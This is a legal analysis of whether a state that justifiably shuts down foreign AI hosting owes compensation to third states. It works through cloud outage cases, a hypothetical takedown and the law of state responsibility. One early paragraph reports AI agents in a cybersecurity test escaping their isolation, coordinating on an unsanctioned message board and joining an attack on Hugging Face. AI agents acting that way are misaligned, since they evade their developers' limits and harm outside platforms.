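# Compensation for Third Parties Harmed When a State Justifiably Shuts Down AI Hosting Abroad

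## How a takedown harms outsiders, and the law needed to follow a claim

A hosting takedown stops the servers or network on which an AI system runs, along with everything else that runs there. A state might do this to a data center abroad to stop an AI system that nobody controls. Because many customers rent computers in the same data center, the takedown can also cut off hospitals, banks and government offices in countries that had nothing to do with the AI system or the decision to stop it. Whether the state that acted must pay for their losses, even if it had good reason to act, is a question for the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks its international obligations.

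The acting state is the state that carries out or orders the takedown, and the host state is the state that has the servers on its territory. A third state is any state, including an innocent host state, that did no wrong in the matter but suffers loss from the takedown.

A government might want to be able to take down AI hosting because AI agents have already acted together outside the limits their developer set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had a known operator, which others might not. No state is publicly known to have taken down an AI system's hosting, so the best evidence on side effects comes from accidents.

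### How shared hosting spreads a failure

A cloud company rents out computing power and usually divides each physical server among several customers. Google groups its data centers into regions, such as London or Paris, and splits each region into zones that are supposed to fail separately. A business can rent servers in London and serve people in Singapore, who will probably never know where the machines are.

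Tenants in the same building share its electricity supply, its network link and the control plane, which is the software that starts machines, checks who may log in and directs traffic. An acting state that cannot pick out the AI system's own machines has to shut down one of these shared services, all of which serve every tenant.

The London failure of 20 October 2026 is the best-documented recent example. Google Cloud (2026) traced it to an underground cable fault, which cut the only utility feed then supplying one data center. Engineers had disconnected the second feed for repairs. The backup generators never received a start command because their controller was wired to sensors that still detected live voltage on the disconnected feed. The batteries ran down, and the machines lost power at 7:00 a.m.

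Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., after eighty minutes, but most customers had no service until 1:08 p.m., just over six hours after the power failed. Disks that lose power without warning take a long time to recover, and the engineers held other services back to avoid losing data. Anyone estimating the harm from a planned takedown should likewise expect the outage to last well beyond the switch-off.

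The outage also caused problems outside the building. Only one zone lost power, but its work moved automatically to neighboring zones and filled them to capacity, while some control software in the working zones kept sending requests to components in the zone without power. Some customers who had arranged to switch to another zone in an emergency couldn't do so, partly for lack of capacity.

Taking down a whole region would be worse in that no neighboring zone would remain to take the traffic. But it might do less damage if the acting state had access to the control systems and could shut the machines down in order, without harming the disks. An orderly shutdown takes time, however, which the AI system could also use.

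A state that targets a single building may disable a whole cloud region. In April 2023, one of the three buildings in Google's Paris region went offline. The region's control software depended on a database called Spanner, which keeps several copies of its data and works only when a minimum number of them, called a quorum, agree. Google had not spread the copies correctly across the three buildings, so losing one building broke the quorum. Control services for many products then failed across the region, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* page, and the system that manages identities and permissions took about two hours longer to recover than the database did. An outsider planning a takedown would have had little chance of knowing about a mistake that Google itself had evidently missed.

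Even a small trigger can cause a long outage. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop tripped the breakers at a data center in the Netherlands. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the resulting interruption to three of its services lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes.

### Who lost service in October and November 2026

Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and the British digital bank Revolut reported disruptions on the day of the London failure, according to ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026). KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports that some public-sector websites also went down.

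A Google Cloud outage in London may have disrupted payments in a third state, Singapore. *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that at 5:40 p.m. Singapore time, Revolut's status page listed card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals and currency exchange as unavailable. That was 10:40 a.m. in London, more than two hours after power had returned to the data halls. The evidence linking Revolut's disruption to Google comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, but the timing is consistent with it.

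Three weeks later Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world, though this time no building lost power. Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. It said the servers stopped responding under load on 12 November, when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another product had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that some customers were without service for just under a day.

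Both failures were accidents. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage. The failures still show what happens to tenants when a shared component stops, whatever the reason.

The harm from an outage also varies widely from one victim to the next. *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers, 2026) reported that sheriff's offices, courts, state agencies and hospitals in the United States lost email for more than twelve hours. According to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026), however, Unity Health Toronto, a Canadian hospital network, said that losing some email did not affect patient care, and the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom could not receive email but kept its online portal running. Other cases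 were more serious. Some doctors could not send patients important updates about changes to their medication, according to press reports that Tsai collected, and the Japanese government confirmed disruption to its computer systems. A headline that hospitals were "hit" is therefore a poor basis for a claim, and the claimant has to show what stopped working and what harm resulted.

An acting state will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen harm of this type. In July 2026, three months before the London failure, the United Kingdom put Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle under direct supervision as critical suppliers to its financial sector. KSL reported that the stated reason was that an outage at one large provider could disrupt many firms at once.

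The company that runs a data center often comes from a country other than the host state. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that U.S. companies operated 18 percent of them, or 48 percent when weighted by investment. They call this an initial estimate. It relies on public information up to the third quarter of 2024, and they could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects.

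Even so, the finding points to a second way of carrying out a takedown. Instead of breaking into servers abroad, a government may be able to order a company from its own country to switch them off. A commercial operator would then be acting on a foreign government's orders when it shut down a building in the host state that serves customers in any number of other countries.

### The worked case

The following case is invented, and so are its figures. An AI system that nobody controls is running in a cloud region in State B. B has received a warning and has not acted. State A then disables the region remotely for 72 hours. A narrower operation would have taken 48 hours. Three customers outside A and B lose service:

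| Who loses service | State | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A public hospital | C | $6 million |
| A private bank incorporated in D | D | $20 million, of which $12 million is lost profit |
| A government registry | E | $4 million |

A is the acting state, B is the host state, and C, D and E are third states. B's position is less clear than theirs, because A will argue that a government that ignored a warning is not innocent, and B may answer that it had no duty to act or no time to do so.

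The losses total $30 million, of which the bank bears $20 million. Of the bank's share, $8 million is not lost profit. The extra 24 hours will cause A difficulty however good its reasons for acting were, because A must also justify the operation it chose.

### The rules on state responsibility

The main text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The United Nations General Assembly elects the Commission's members, who are legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as customary law, which binds states because states generally follow it and accept it as law.

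Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

Attribution is the link between an act and a state. It is simple if A's armed forces or intelligence service disabled the region, because Article 4 covers the conduct of every state organ. If A ordered a private company to do it, the order is itself the act of an organ, and Article 8 also attributes to a state what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Proof could be the hard part if A denies everything. Attribution also limits B's responsibility. The AI system's behavior does not become B's conduct merely because the servers are in B. B is responsible for its own failure to act, and only if it had a duty to act.

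A state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires, whether the obligation comes from a treaty, custom or another source. The Articles contain no general requirement that the state meant harm or that harm occurred, although a particular obligation may include either. Obligations are owed to particular states, or sometimes to all of them, which matters a great deal for outsiders. A might breach an obligation to B by interfering with computers on B's territory without consent, yet breach no obligation to D.

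A justification, known in the Articles as a "circumstance precluding wrongfulness", stops a breach from counting as wrongful. There are six: consent, self-defense, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Necessity and countermeasures look most useful to A. Necessity, in Article 25, is the plea that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A countermeasure is a breach that a state commits in response to another state's earlier breach, to make that state comply. As the earlier breach, A would point to B's failure to act on the warning. Article 27(b) leaves open whether a state with a good justification must still pay for the material loss it caused, and lawyers disagree about the answer.

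If A has no justification, Article 31 requires it to make full reparation. Reparation can take the form of restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation in money, or satisfaction, such as an apology. Restitution would help little here, because A can let the servers restart but cannot restore the 72 hours the hospital lost. Compensation under Article 36 covers damage that can be assessed in money, including lost profit to the extent the claimant establishes it.

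All of this depends on the distinction between a loss and a legal injury. A loss is harm to someone's money, health or work. A legal injury, as the term is used here, is the violation of a right. (Article 31 uses "injury" more broadly, to include the damage itself.) Either can exist without the other. If A's operation violated B's sovereignty, B has a legal injury even if nobody in B suffered a loss. Revolut's customers in Singapore lost service in October, but no state had broken an obligation to Singapore, so Singapore had no claim against another state.

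The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, made the same distinction in 1970 in the *Barcelona Traction* case. Belgium had brought a claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that had gone bankrupt in Spain. The Court rejected the claim because the measures Belgium complained of had been directed at the company. They had harmed the shareholders' interests, but the Court held that a state is responsible only if it infringes a right. It compared the shareholders to creditors, who cannot sue someone who causes them loss by wronging their debtor.

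A hospital that rents servers from a cloud company is in a similar position to the creditor. A can argue that it interfered with the cloud company's machines in B, and that the hospital in C merely had a contract with that company. To answer this, C must show that A owed an obligation to C itself.

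## Finding an obligation that was broken toward each state that lost service

To recover any of the hospital's $6 million loss under the law of state responsibility, C must first name an obligation that A had toward C and show that A broke it. A's reasons for acting matter only after that. If A broke no obligation to C, A has nothing to justify, and the question Article 27(b) leaves open, whether A must still pay, does not arise.

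CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, follows the same order. One state floods another's government servers with traffic because the other ignored a request for help. The analysis considers countermeasures only if the attack is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation.

C has to look outside the Articles for that obligation. In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission explains that states' obligations come from treaties and custom, not from the Articles. A treaty can also require a state to pay compensation for a lawful act, but C would still have to find such a treaty.

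### Whose act the takedown is

A takedown can happen in three ways: B closes its own data center, A orders a company from A to switch off the region, or A disables the servers itself.

If B closes the data center, the act is B's under Article 4. The Commission counts courts, legislatures and local officials as state organs, so a town inspector who closes the building acts for B just as its defense minister would. The act is still B's if A asked for it, because a request doesn't make B's officials organs of A.

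Something close to the second method happened in June 2026, when the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July. The order concerned access to models rather than hosting, but it cut off a service in many countries by instructing one domestic company.

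An order of this kind is the state's own act, and under Article 8 the company's compliance is too. The International Law Commission treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives in that article, so a written order is enough. The order's legality under A's own law is irrelevant, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful.

Without an order, C has a harder case. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to attribute all the conduct of the contras to the United States, despite its heavy funding and support. The court required effective control of the particular operations in which the violations occurred. A cloud company's dependence on government contracts would fall well short of that. Requests are harder to classify. Perez describes OpenAI delaying a model release in 2026 at the U.S. government's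 request, under protest, on the basis of voluntary agreements. If A had made a similar request, A would say that the company made its own choice.

A company may also shut down more than A ordered, such as a whole region because it cannot isolate the AI system's machines. The Commission asks whether the excess was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Here it looks incidental, since the company had no narrower way to obey.

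The rule is stricter for a state's own personnel. Article 7 attributes to a state whatever its organs do in their official capacity, even against orders. If A told its cyber unit to restore service after 48 hours and the unit took 72, A is responsible for all 72 hours. If a company instead kept the region offline for the extra day for its own reasons, A could dispute responsibility for those last 24 hours, unless A had effective control of the operation throughout.

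State ownership alone also does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the government uses its ownership to obtain a particular result or the law gives the company public powers. Article 5 covers companies with public powers, and it might apply if A's law authorized cloud companies to order emergency shutdowns on the government's behalf.

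Attribution is simple when A disables the servers itself, as in the worked case. It is also simple when A hires contractors to do it, because they act on A's instructions.

### What A owes the host state

B does not breach an obligation to itself by closing a building on its own territory, and it may have had a duty to close it. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, a duty lawyers call due diligence. CCDCOE lists France, Germany and Japan among the states that accept this duty as binding in cyberspace, and Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among those that have called it voluntary or unsettled. Due diligence does little to help C, D and E, because it protects only rights that a state already has.

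A's order to its own company raises a question of jurisdiction. States may generally give orders to their own nationals, including about what they do abroad. But the company that runs a data center in B is often a subsidiary incorporated in B, which makes it B's national. In 1982 a court in The Hague refused to let Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, use a U.S. export ban to justify not delivering equipment. It found no basis in international law for the United States to regulate the Dutch company's sale. That was a contract dispute, but B could use the same reasoning. B's argument is weaker if the parent company owns the servers and its engineers turn them off from A.

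When A acts alone, B's main claim is that A violated B's territorial sovereignty, meaning B's exclusive authority over its own territory. Costa Rica's national position describes this as first of all the right to make law, judge and enforce there. If A sent a team to blow up the power supply, it would violate B's sovereignty and very probably the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. States disagree about remote operations that cause no physical damage.

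States disagree on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) sorts national positions into three models: sovereignty as international authority, as only a principle, and as more than a principle. If it is only a principle, A's remote takedown is lawful toward B unless it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention.

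The United Kingdom took roughly that view in 2021, when it said that sovereignty alone did not provide a specific rule for cyber operations beyond non-intervention. It still seems to hold that view. In the July talks on cyber security recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the British delegate listed the subjects on which the United Kingdom had published detailed positions. The list covered intervention, countermeasures, force and armed conflict, but not sovereignty.

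Thailand takes the opposite view. Under its 2025 position, sovereignty applies in full and a cyber operation below the level of force is still an internationally wrongful act, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. The African Union's 2024 common position is stricter about access, treating any unauthorized entry by a state into computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, however small the harm. China would probably go at least as far, since its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) adds "digital sovereignty" to the cyber sovereignty it already advocated.

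The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), made at the July talks, is less useful than it looks because it includes sovereignty among "fundamental principles and rules" without saying whether it is a principle or a rule. The statement also counts more than 100 states that have published positions, alone or in groups. A claimant should begin with what A has published, because A will find it awkward to deny a rule it has asserted against others.

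If sovereignty is a rule, B's claim is strong. A entered computers in B without consent and shut down a whole cloud region for three days, which is more than a negligible effect.

### Whether loss of service in C violates C's sovereignty

C's position is different because A did not access any computers in C. The hospital's own computers kept running, but the rented servers they depended on stopped responding. The African Union's strict rule against unauthorized access therefore gives a claim to B but not to C.

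C would do better to rely on a position that looks at effects, such as Canada's from 2022, which CCDCOE reproduces. Canada considers that a violation can include loss of function in equipment that relies on the affected infrastructure, and it counts unintended consequences as well as intended ones. Both points fit the hospital, whose admissions desks and image archive stopped working because of servers elsewhere. However, Canada does not say whether the equipment and infrastructure may be in different countries. France's 2019 position also covers effects that another state produces on French territory by digital means. At the July 2026 talks recorded by the United Nations, Costa Rica said some cyber operations can be legally significant when they cause "loss of functionality".

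Canada also says that a state does not need consent for every activity that causes some loss of function abroad, and that negligible effects are not a violation. A would argue that one hospital's trouble is negligible on the scale of a country, and C would respond with any evidence it had of canceled operations and diverted ambulances. If a hospital lost email but kept treating patients, as the Toronto network did in November 2026, the effects would probably count as negligible.

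The theory's lack of an obvious limit gives A a better argument than the size of the harm does. Governments routinely close, sanction and regulate companies with foreign customers. If every resulting loss of service violated the sovereignty of the customers' states, a bank regulator could violate the sovereignty of forty states by closing one payment company. C can try to limit the theory to covert or forcible operations, arguing that A hacked the servers rather than regulating them. But A intruded on B's territory, and under *Barcelona Traction* C cannot invoke B's right.

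At the July talks, Israel urged caution about applying rules made for physical territory to cyberspace, partly because data crosses borders and relies on privately owned infrastructure. No international court has decided the point. C has an arguable claim, but a tribunal could reasonably reject it.

E can make the same argument about effects, and a second one that avoids some of its problems. States that treat sovereignty as a rule often count interference with inherently governmental functions as a separate violation that requires no physical damage. Costa Rica listed it separately in July. If people in E could not register births or land sales for three days, the shutdown interrupted a function that only the state performs. C could make a similar argument about its public hospital, but private hospitals do the same work in many countries, so health care is harder to describe as inherently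 governmental.

A would reply that it never aimed at the registry, and that E chose to run a public function on commercial servers in another country. That choice does weaken E's position. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state data in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. A similar agreement between E and B would bind only B, so E could use it if B closed the region, but not against A.

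### Non-intervention and the need for coercion

The ban on intervention is easier to rely on in one respect, because states broadly agree that it is binding. In *Nicaragua*, the Court described it as a ban on using coercion over matters that each state may decide freely, such as its economic and political system. Running a public hospital or a registry is such a matter. Coercion is harder to show, because A wanted nothing from C, D or E and may not have known that their customers were there.

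How much that matters depends on what coercion means. On the narrow view, a state coerces another when it tries to force a change in the other's decisions. On a broader view, a state also coerces another when it takes away the other's control over something it is entitled to run. The United Kingdom moved toward the broader view in 2022, when its attorney general, Suella Braverman, said that operations breaching the rule against intervention would include coercively preventing the supply of essential medical services, or of financial services crucial to a state's financial system. So even a government that recognizes no separate rule of sovereignty may accept a view of coercion that gives C a basis for arguing that an obligation was broken.

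Even on that view the interference must be coercive, and it is hard to call an accidental side effect coercive. New Zealand told the July talks that states agree coercive cyber operations break the rule but that the threshold is "less settled". Costa Rica said that coercive operations against essential services or public administration "may raise questions", which commits it to very little. C and E should plead non-intervention, but only as a second argument. B has a better chance with it. If B had decided to keep the region running, A overrode B's choice about its own territory.

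C might also allege a use of force. Ireland accepts that a cyber operation can amount to force without physical damage, for example where it significantly impairs the functioning of critical infrastructure. But Ireland compares the operation's scale and effects with those of a physical attack, and three days without rented servers at one hospital is far less serious than such an attack.

### The telecommunications treaty

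The Constitution of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, is a treaty that nearly every state has joined. Its obligations run between all its members, so relying on it would spare C the argument over sovereignty. But it applies to telecommunication, meaning the sending and receiving of signals, which doesn't include storing a patient's records on a server or running the software that reads them. The treaty therefore fits better if A shuts off the region's network link than if it shuts off the machines.

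Article 34 lets members, acting under their national law, cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to their security. B could use it against the AI system's traffic, but it fits the hospital's traffic poorly because that traffic endangered nobody. To cut off the hospital's traffic, B would need Article 35, which lets a member suspend the international service, generally or in part, if it immediately notifies every other member through the Secretary-General.

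The duty to notify gives C, D and E their clearest treaty right if B closes the region. If B suspends the service without telling anyone, it breaks an obligation to each of them. That breach may bring little compensation, because most of the loss comes from the outage rather than the lack of notice. C would have to show that prompt notice would have let the hospital move to other servers or switch to paper in time.

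Neither article helps A justify going into B. Both reserve a member's power over telecommunications under its own authority, so it would be strange to read them as permission to disable equipment in another country.

The treaty also does not clearly forbid what A did. Article 38 requires members to safeguard telecommunication installations "within their jurisdiction", so the duty to protect the region's network equipment falls on B. Another provision of the article is closer to A's conduct. In it, members "recognize the necessity" of practical measures to stop electrical apparatus from disrupting installations in other countries. That wording is a weak basis for a claim, and the provision seems meant for interference from equipment. It would also protect the installations in B, whereas C lost the use of them. A hospital might invoke Article 40, which gives absolute priority to telecommunications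 concerning safety of life, but that article ranks messages on a working service and does not oblige anyone to keep the service working.

A will rely most on Article 36, in which members accept no responsibility toward users of international telecommunication services, particularly for damages. The hospital, the bank and the registry are all users. C should answer that it is claiming for a breach of A's obligation to C as a state, which Article 36 does not mention. This answer is weaker for D, whose claim depends entirely on a private user's loss. E's position is unusual because its registry is both a user and part of the state.

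These articles are unlikely to change soon. Before the ITU's conference in November 2026, the United States and member states of the African Telecommunications Union (ATU) both asked for no change to the Constitution, each in a document titled *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference agreed on priorities for subjects including artificial intelligence and resilience. Any amendment binds only members that ratify it, so a claimant should check which text applies between the two states.

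### Why the bank's loss may breach nothing

D has the largest loss, $20 million, but the weakest legal basis for a claim. It cannot point to a public function that stopped or to patients at risk, so it has to argue that A violated D's rights by causing a private company to lose money. General international law has no rule that makes such a loss, by itself, a violation of a state's rights.

In *Nicaragua*, the United States had deliberately imposed a trade embargo that did some harm to Nicaragua's economy. The Court found that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship between the two countries, but not the customary ban on intervention. It held that a state does not have to keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The same reasoning largely protects A if it orders its own company to stop serving foreigners, as the United States did in June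 2026.

D can reply that A did much more than refuse to trade, since it disabled someone else's equipment. That argument helps B, where the equipment was, but it does not show that A violated a right of D's. D's position would be stronger if the outage had stopped payments across the country, because D could then argue that it had lost control of its financial system, one of Braverman's examples. A single bank's lost business is not nearly enough for that argument. D should check its trade and other treaties with A for a specific promise. Investment treaties and human rights law may also give companies and patients their own claims.

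### The result for each state

The last column covers the worked case, in which A disabled the region remotely. The other two columns show how the answer would change if A had used a different method.

| State | B closes the region | A orders its own company | A disables the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (host) | No breach | Arguable, mainly if the company is incorporated in B | Breach of sovereignty, if sovereignty is a rule; non-intervention arguable |
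| C (public hospital) | At most, B's failure to notify under the ITU Constitution | Weak without a specific treaty | Arguable breach of sovereignty through loss of function |
| D (private bank) | At most, failure to notify | Probably none without a specific treaty | Probably none without a specific treaty |
| E (government registry) | Failure to notify, or breach of a hosting agreement with B | Weak, though E can argue interference with a governmental function | The best third-state claim: interference with a governmental function |

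C and E, whose claims are together worth $10 million, can therefore move on to whether A's action was justified, though A will contest both claims. The bank's $20 million claim, two-thirds of the total, probably fails before that question arises.

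## Checking whether the justification covers the harm to each state

The same takedown can be justified toward one state and wrongful toward another. A tribunal therefore has to decide separately whether A has a justification toward B, C and E, even if A had a good reason to act.

Several justifications depend on what the complaining state did. A can invoke consent only against a state that agreed to the shutdown, and countermeasures only against a state that broke the law first. C and E did neither. Necessity can apply even against a state that did nothing, so A will rely on it most in answering them.

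If A violated a state's rights and no justification applies to that state, A owes it full reparation. If a justification does apply, the takedown was not wrongful toward that state, and only the question of compensation under Article 27(b) remains.

### Countermeasures work only against the host state

A would argue that B broke its duty of due diligence toward A by ignoring the warning, and that disabling the region was A's response.

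Article 22 removes the wrongfulness of a response like this only "if and to the extent" that it is a countermeasure against the state that committed the earlier breach. Under Article 49, the injured state may take countermeasures only to make the responsible state end the breach and repair the harm. It may suspend only obligations that it owes to that state, and must do so, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume them later.

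A would struggle to meet these conditions even against B. Not every state accepts due diligence as binding in cyberspace, so B may not have broken any obligation. *Countermeasures*, which reprints the Commission's commentary alongside later decisions, explains that a state acting on its own assessment, as A would be, may itself be responsible if the assessment is wrong.

The takedown's purpose also makes it hard to justify as a countermeasure. A countermeasure is meant to pressure the other state to meet its obligation, but State A shut down the hosting itself and left State B with little to comply with. State A also has to call on State B to comply before acting, and a warning from someone else would not count as State A's demand.

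Even if A meets every condition, it has a defence only against B's claim. The commentary to Article 49 is explicit that a countermeasure that also breaks an obligation to a third state remains wrongful toward that state. Article 22 has the same limit, since it covers only measures "taken against" the state responsible for the first breach.

A third state cannot complain about a loss if none of its rights were breached. The commentary gives the example of a state that suspends another's transit rights as a countermeasure, which may harm other states that have no rights of their own in the matter. The same rule applies when a state suspends a trade agreement and companies lose business or even go bankrupt.

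Under these two rules, a countermeasure against B gives A no defense against anyone else. A doesn't need a justification for the bank's loss if it broke no obligation to D, and B's earlier misconduct does not justify any breach of an obligation to C.

Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, gives an example close to a hosting takedown, in which a state responds to a hostile cyber operation by shutting down foreign infrastructure that a wider region needs for its communications. The shutdown may be a lawful countermeasure against one state and still breach obligations to other states. Schaller concludes that the acting state would then have to rely on necessity.

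### The *Cysne* award and unintended harm

The limit is older than the Articles. On 28 May 1915 a German submarine stopped and sank the *Cysne*, a neutral Portuguese steamer carrying pit props from Porto to a British firm. Nearly six weeks earlier, Germany had put pit props on its list of absolute contraband, the goods that a state at war has the widest power to seize from neutral ships. Germany called the change a reprisal against Britain and its allies for departing from the Declaration of London, a 1909 text on naval warfare.

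Portugal took the case to arbitration and won on this point in 1930. The published report, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1933), says in a headnote that reprisals are lawful only against the state that broke the law and violate international law toward every other state they affect. Germany therefore could not use Britain's conduct as a defense against Portugal's claim.

In the arbitration, Germany and Portugal both accepted that the Declaration of London, though never ratified, set out recognized law, so Portugal could name a rule that protected its ships. C has no rule as definite. Germany also argued that its own prize court had upheld the sinking. The arbitrators accepted that nobody could appeal the court's judgment, but held that Germany would still be liable to Portugal if the judgment violated international law. A could expect the same answer if its own courts had approved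 the takedown.

A will prefer another passage, in which the arbitrators admitted that a legitimate reprisal may affect the nationals of an innocent state. They called this "an indirect and unintentional consequence" that states try to avoid or limit. The passage helps A because A never aimed at the hospital, whereas Germany had aimed at the *Cysne*.

The International Law Commission quoted this passage in 2001 but used a different test. Under its commentary, indirect effects on outsiders do not make a countermeasure unlawful if they involve no "independent breach" of an obligation to those outsiders. The test is therefore whether A violated one of C's rights, whatever A intended. A's lack of intent could still matter earlier, when C tries to show that it had such a right. Canada's view that unintended effects can violate sovereignty would help C at that stage.

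The *Cysne* concerned wartime armed reprisals, whereas countermeasures may not involve force. The Commission nevertheless applied the same principle to both. It cited *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, in which the International Court of Justice said that a countermeasure must be directed against the state that committed the earlier wrong.

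### Companies from the state that broke the law first

A harder question is whether a countermeasure against a state also defeats the claims of that state's own companies. Three tribunals disagreed on this in disputes about sweeteners.

In 2002 Mexico put a 20 percent tax on soft drinks containing any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax hurt American companies that sold high-fructose corn syrup to Mexican bottlers. Whitsitt (2009), in *Tribunal rejects the Defense of Countermeasures*, traces the dispute to Mexico's accusation that the United States was restricting sugar imports from Mexican producers. The American companies brought claims under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States.

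Mexico lost all three cases. In *Archer Daniels Midland* (2007), however, the majority accepted that a countermeasure could in principle defeat a company's claim. It reasoned that states had made NAFTA's promises about the treatment of investors to each other, and that the companies had only a procedural right to sue over them. Mexico's defense failed on the facts because the tribunal found that the tax was disproportionate and that Mexico had not adopted it to make the United States comply.

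The *Corn Products* tribunal took the opposite view less than two months later. Its *Decision on Responsibility* (2008), issued through ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, held that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own. An investor sued in its own name, kept any compensation, and could make arguments that its government opposed. The tribunal found it counterintuitive that a company would do this merely to enforce its government's rights. Corn Products was therefore a third party to the dispute between the two governments, and a countermeasure could not remove its rights.

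Mexico had relied on a 1978 arbitration about air services. France had stopped Pan American from running a service to Paris with a change of aircraft in London, and the United States had threatened to block Air France's flights to the American west coast. The arbitrators accepted the American threat as a lawful countermeasure even though an airline would have borne the cost. The *Corn Products* tribunal answered that the earlier case was between two governments and concerned their rights, not the airlines'.

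*Cargill* (2009) followed *Corn Products*. *Revisiting the availability of countermeasures in investment arbitration* sets out the same reasoning in general terms: if a treaty gives investors direct rights, a countermeasure can excuse a breach toward their home state but not toward them. A two-to-one split among tribunals is still a weak basis for a general rule, especially as all three were interpreting the same treaty.

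The bank in D does not need to win this debate, because D did nothing wrong and a countermeasure against B could not defeat any right that the bank or D has. The dispute matters more to companies from B. If B's nationals own the data center and have treaty rights against A, A will cite *Archer Daniels Midland* and they will cite *Corn Products*. But the treaty would have to protect property outside A's territory, which investment treaties usually do not.

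### Necessity and the innocent state

A can instead plead necessity, even against a state that did nothing wrong, but Article 25 sets strict conditions. The takedown must have been the only way to avert the peril, and it must not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the state or states to which A owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation.

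A growing number of governments accept that necessity can apply to cyber emergencies. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, cites France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Norway, whose position is the most specific, holds that a state may, under certain conditions, disrupt a hostile operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty.

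Lahmann tests the plea on a hypothetical attack in which malware is raising the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline. Specialists trace the malware to a server near Moscow but can't tell who owns it, and the pipeline may burst within hours. Norway considers destroying the server remotely. The scenario involves only one host state and leaves out any other users of the server. When A shuts down a cloud region, it has to establish its plea against every state whose rights it breached.

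State A would have few precedents to guide it. In 2017, Schaller knew of no state practice showing how a government would plead necessity over a cyber incident.

#### Whether the hospital's trouble defeats the plea

C's best answer is that A seriously damaged one of C's essential interests to protect its own. The Commission declined to list essential interests because what counts as essential depends so much on the circumstances. Governments often use lists of critical infrastructure as a guide. Schaller notes that in 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on a common definition of critical infrastructure and identified health care as critical in all five countries. Several of them added banking and government facilities.

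A is likely to use such a list too. If the AI system threatened A's hospitals or power grid, A would call them essential interests, and could then hardly deny that C's health service is one. But Germany, in a position Lahmann quotes, considers how much the infrastructure matters to the state as a whole. By that test, a hospital that is one of two hundred might matter less than the only one in a small country with an intensive care unit for newborns.

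C also has to show that the impairment was serious, and the hospital's $6 million loss does not prove it. A tribunal will ask whether the emergency department closed, whether urgent treatment was delayed, and whether anyone died as a result. If the staff worked on paper for three days and caught up within a month, the plea probably still holds.

C can establish a breach and still lose to A's plea of necessity if the effects on C fall in a middle range. If they were negligible, A probably did not violate C's sovereignty. If they were serious enough to impair an essential interest, necessity fails and A owes C full reparation. One hospital's outage could easily fall between those levels.

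E has the better claim that A broke an obligation, but its position is weaker on this point. Interfering with a governmental function may be a breach without doing lasting damage to that function. People who could not register a birth or a land sale on Monday could do so on Thursday. But Schaller raises the possibility that voter registration systems are critical infrastructure. If E's registry held the electoral roll and went down just before a vote, E could argue that the three-day outage did serious damage.

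#### Whose interests count against whom

A tribunal must also decide whether B can rely on the harm to C. Article 25 refers to the essential interests of the state or states "towards which the obligation exists". A's obligation not to interfere with computers in B is owed to B. On that wording, the closure of an emergency department in C prevents A from pleading necessity against C but not against B.

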